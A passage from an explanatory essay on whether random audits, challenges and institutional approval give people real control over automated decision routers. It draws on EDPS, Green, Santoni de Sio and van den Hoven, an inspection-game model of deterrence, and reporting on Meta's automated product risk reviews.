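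At Pinterest, experts study violations that keep appearing in the daily samples. They pass new threats to the people responsible for enforcement and use incorrect flags to improve the language model's instructions. Dobi and colleagues describe this process but don't name any removal threshold or enforcement model that Pinterest changed as a result.

Pinterest uses the daily samples to test changes. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts content into bands by model score and uses the samples to estimate the share of each band that belongs to a given category. The method can then estimate the category's prevalence in an experiment from the scores, without new labels. In about 300 checks, its 95% confidence intervals contained the language model's direct estimate 92% of the time.

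In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out content that scored 0.70 or more for one category. The category's share of views fell from 3.6% to 2.9% by direct labelling and from 3.8% to 2.8% by the cheaper method. Both methods detected the effect, but the cheaper one made it look larger. This is good evidence that sampling can help a company choose a threshold, although the experiment was a planned test of a filter, not a response to a fault found by an audit.

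Other published reviews start from selected cases or from legal duties. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* tracks what the company did about 326 recommendations from the board, an independent body that reviews some of its moderation decisions and advises on policy. The DSA also requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, and Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) sets out its response to one. These audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, and can find a faulty procedure without measuring how often the software is wrong.

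## Whether these reviews give humans control over the router

People who review a router's cases may learn that it automates too much and still be unable to change its routing rule. Control over a router consists of three powers: to see the cases it leaves to the machine, to change its rule, and to change the decision in an individual case. An operator can grant reviewers any one of these without the other two.

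### What audits and challenges provide

A random draw lets people review automated cases without relying on the router to select them, provided the audit list is complete. At a 1% audit rate, every wrong automated decision has a 1% chance of reaching a reviewer, regardless of the machine's confidence.

An audit doesn't create the binding authority needed to change the router's rule. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise grades based on schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

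Reviewers can change only the decisions they review. At a 1% audit rate, 99% of the automated errors stand unless someone challenges them. Even if people successfully challenge a fifth of those, about 713 of the week's 900 errors remain. Changing the routing rule can do much more. Withdrawing the misread invoices from automation prevents 180 wrong decisions a week, whereas a 1% audit would have corrected about two of them.

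Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment office staff could override it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, management prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

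EDPS objects to sampling because people outside the sample may have no immediate way to correct a mistake. That is true, and a good reason to offer challenges alongside audits. EDPS also objects that sampling happens after decisions take effect, but an operator can avoid this by holding the sampled cases, as Canada did with visa applications.

To reduce these problems, EDPS asks operators to sample a representative range of people, and to sample more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. It also asks them to use the findings to update the system and train its operators, and to be open about their methods. Sampling low-confidence cases more heavily makes sense only if high-confidence cases keep a reasonable chance of selection. Using the findings to update the system comes close to giving humans control over the rule, but EDPS doesn't specify who must make the update or what happens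 if nobody does.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means that humans should stay in control of decisions to use force and remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, and also applies them to automated decisions outside the military.

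They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough for human control, because that person may influence only a minor part of the process or have too little information to do more than press a button. The people who review deferred cases are in a similar position, since they decide 10,000 cases a week but don't control the rule that selects them.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. It must also respond correctly if those facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

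There is good reason to defer a case if the machine is likely to get it wrong or if a mistake would do serious harm. A router that tracks these reasons would defer the invoices in the new layout. The router in the running example automates them with 97% confidence, although the machine misreads 40% of them.

A random audit can reveal this failure, but only after such invoices arrive. If every wolf picture has snow and no husky picture does, an audit of any size will find no errors in a classifier that relies on the snow. To find this fault in advance, the operator has to test deliberately varied cases, such as huskies in the snow.

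Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of devices and people to stand between a human reason and its effect, so the tracking condition can fairly be applied to the router together with its auditors and the person who can change its rule. This larger system can respond to reasons that the router misses, though it may be slow. Suppose that results take two weeks to arrive, reviewers need two more to recognise the pattern, and a manager takes another week to withdraw the invoices. By then the machine will have made about 900 wrong decisions.

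The reliability required depends on the purpose, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. A five-week delay may be tolerable for invoices, which a company can correct, but not for irreversible decisions. If no one has the authority to change the rule, the larger system never responds and fails the condition.

Tracing requires that people can link an outcome to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. A pilot who will depend on an automatic collision avoidance system should check beforehand that it allows the right response in an emergency, or have someone else check. The system's designers have a duty to make that check possible.

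Audits help with tracing because they record what people knew. If a manager learns from an audit that the machine misreads 40% of the new invoices and still leaves them automated, the next week's errors trace back to that manager. A manager who never ordered an audit can't easily plead ignorance, because the manager had a duty to check. However, it can still be unclear who is responsible if a vendor supplies the confidence scores, an engineer sets the threshold and a committee receives the results, so the operator has to name someone who must act on them.

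Even a system that meets both conditions can serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override risk assessment tools, but they frequently do so to detain defendants whom the tools recommended releasing.

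Many of the laws also give people a right to ask for human review. Green considers this right weak protection because it puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and lets their owners shift the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. A random audit can falsely reassure people in the same way, as when Lavender's lists were reportedly approved after a sample showed 90% accuracy.

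Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which puts the main safeguard before adoption. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses, including predictive policing, however accurate the algorithm is.

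EDPS accepts much of this argument. It warns that relying on human operators can legitimise defective systems, and it supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. But it also holds that human oversight can be effective when overseers have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It takes these four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. A random auditor may have good information about the sampled cases but no way to intervene in the rest.

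It can be hard to ensure that reviewers have good intentions. EDPS cites a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Auditors who work for the operator may also put its interests first.

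### The reply from defenders of review

Defenders of random audits can point out that Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, while a random audit measures the algorithm over many decisions. In a blind review, the reviewers decide the case themselves, so they don't have to judge the machine's answer. Green notes that making a prediction is easier than evaluating an algorithm's prediction, and cites evidence that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision first.

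Institutional oversight also needs audits. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how people and algorithms work together after they adopt a system, rather than simply remove human oversight. A city council that approved a system because of last year's tests can't know whether it is still accurate without new labels for cases the machine decided.

Defenders can also design the oversight to allow for human failure. EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) called institutionalised distrust. Overseers would serve limited terms and make decisions in groups, organisations would publish tests of how well the oversight worked, and people could challenge it in court. Laux acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee a risk-free system, and EDPS adds that it might fail in an organisation whose norms are biased.

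The defence is weaker if the machine is better than its reviewers, because most of their objections will probably be mistaken. An operator that adopted every reviewer's answer without a second opinion would then add more errors than it removed.

Audits also can't show whether an agency should use a system at all. Green points out that more accurate facial recognition could make unjust surveillance more effective, and that better human oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. Audits are therefore better used as part of institutional oversight than as a substitute for it.

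### When the risk of an audit changes behaviour

An audit can prevent some errors without finding them, because people may behave differently if they expect someone to check. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose a vendor gains $g$ by breaking a rule, for example by automating a case that its contract requires it to defer. If an audit catches the violation, the vendor loses the gain and pays a penalty $L$. With a probability $p$ of getting caught, the vendor's expected gain is

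$$(1-p)g - pL$$

Breaking the rule doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

$$p \geq \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If each violation saves the vendor \$10, a 1% audit deters violations when the penalty is at least \$990. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught, which is lower than the audit rate if reviewers miss violations. If they recognise only 80% of them, the penalty has to be at least \$1,240.

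The penalty should apply to broken rules, since even an honest vendor's machine makes mistakes. A fine of \$990 for every error in the weekly audit would cost a vendor with a 1% error rate about \$8,900 a week, which it would probably add to its price.

The auditor also has to commit to the audit rate in advance. Once the audits deter violations, there will be few to catch, so the audits will look like a waste of money. But if the auditor stops, breaking the rule will be worthwhile again.

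A fixed classifier gives the same answer to a case whether auditors check 1% of cases or all of them, so the threat of a penalty can't improve it. Accuracy improves only if people use the audit results to retrain or replace the classifier. The threat can deter a vendor from leaving cases off the audit list, or a manager from trying to save money by setting the threshold too low.

For a large company, the penalty may have to be very large. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay \$25 billion over false statements about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. If the chance of detection were 1%, that penalty would deter violations worth up to about \$250 million. The ruling didn't concern skipped reviews, so it gives only a sense of scale. The company also pays the penalty, while the person who decides to skip a review may be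 a manager under pressure to launch a product on time.

### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has automated many of the reviews meant to catch privacy and safety risks before it launches a product. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" from an AI system that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team would then verify that it had met the requirements.

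Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits automated decisions on projects no person assesses. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The plan allows manual reviews, but product teams decide whether to request them. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team therefore has a reason to avoid a review that might delay its launch. Users, who would bear much of the harm, usually can't ask for a review before launch because they don't know the product is coming.

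Meta doesn't appear to have published who selects the projects for audit, whether the selection is random or how many it covers. The number matters because serious failures may be rare, and a small audit could miss them all. Protti (2026) says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Suppose it conducts 20,000, the system automates 90% of them, and 18 of those 18,000 approvals would lead to serious harm. A 1% audit would have about a 17% chance of including at least one of the 18. Raising that chance to 95% would require auditing about 2,800 of the automated reviews, or 15%.

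**Who sees the results?** An outside assessor already examines Meta's wider privacy programme under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The first report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the privacy committee of Meta's board (Protti, 2021, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*). The public received a redacted version, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The assessor praised the company's progress but found gaps and weaknesses that needed substantial further work. That report predates the new system, and an assessment of a whole programme needn't include an error rate for automated decisions.

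Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve products before they could go out to billions of users. Product teams now decide whether to seek a manual review. EMARKETER cites a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose authority to delay launches. According to the internal documents, Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

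*Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut an unspecified number of risk jobs in October 2025 because technology could handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported number at more than 100. The cuts may leave fewer people to audit the system or take over if it fails, though they don't prove that reviews got worse.

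In the 2026 account, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases while experts double-check for accuracy. If the experts check every result, that is far more human review than the 2025 documents describe. But Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and gives no audit rate, error rate or number of delayed launches.

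A settlement on online safety may provide more information. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy that wrote the first FTC assessment of Meta, says the settlement requires third-party audits and public reporting of their findings. These audits would help answer the questions about automated reviews only if they covered the system that does them and reported its errors.

An independent auditor would also need a standard separate from Meta's past approvals. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the advocacy group EPIC, argues that an AI model trained on those approvals will learn to accept the same risks. It also claims that AI can't identify new risks because it only repeats patterns, which overstates the limits of current models. The concern about past approvals is more convincing, and it also applies to human auditors. Meta's legal, policy and engineering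 staff had approved guidelines that let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. If the same staff had audited an automated approval of that feature, they might have recorded no error.

### Questions to ask about a real scheme

A written policy can answer some of the questions below, but most of them need records of what people actually did.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
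|---|---|
| Can the audit select every automated case? | A count of arrivals from a separate system that matches the audit list, including cases closed by fixed rules |
| Can the operator predict or influence the draw? | The source of the random numbers, and an outsider's successful repeat of the draw |
| Do reviewers recognise errors? | Their results on inserted errors and on cases known to be correct, judged without seeing the machine's answer |
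| Who can change the router? | A named person with written authority to change the threshold, withdraw a category or stop automation |
| Does that person have to act? | Responses and deadlines fixed in advance, with a record of every alarm and what followed |
| Can affected people get a decision changed? | Notices telling them how to ask, waiting times, and the number of requests and corrections by group |
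| Does a correction reach similar cases? | Records of searches for the same fault and of past decisions that the operator reopened |
| Does anyone gain by avoiding review? | Contracts, performance targets and penalties for the people who choose what gets reviewed |
| Can outsiders check the results? | Published sample sizes, definitions of an error and error counts, with full access for a regulator |
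| Should a machine make these decisions at all? | A public justification and an approval process that could have ended in refusal |

The most direct evidence of control is a dated record showing that an audit found a fault, someone changed the router because of it, and later samples contained fewer such errors. A scheme may have no such record because the machine works well or because nobody acts on the findings. To find out which, the operator can run a drill. The operator adds a batch of known misread invoices to the audit without telling the reviewers or the manager who can withdraw the category, measures how long the manager takes to order the withdrawal, and cancels the order before it affects real cases. If the drill takes six weeks, a real fault of the same size would cause about 1,080 wrong decisions before anyone stopped it.
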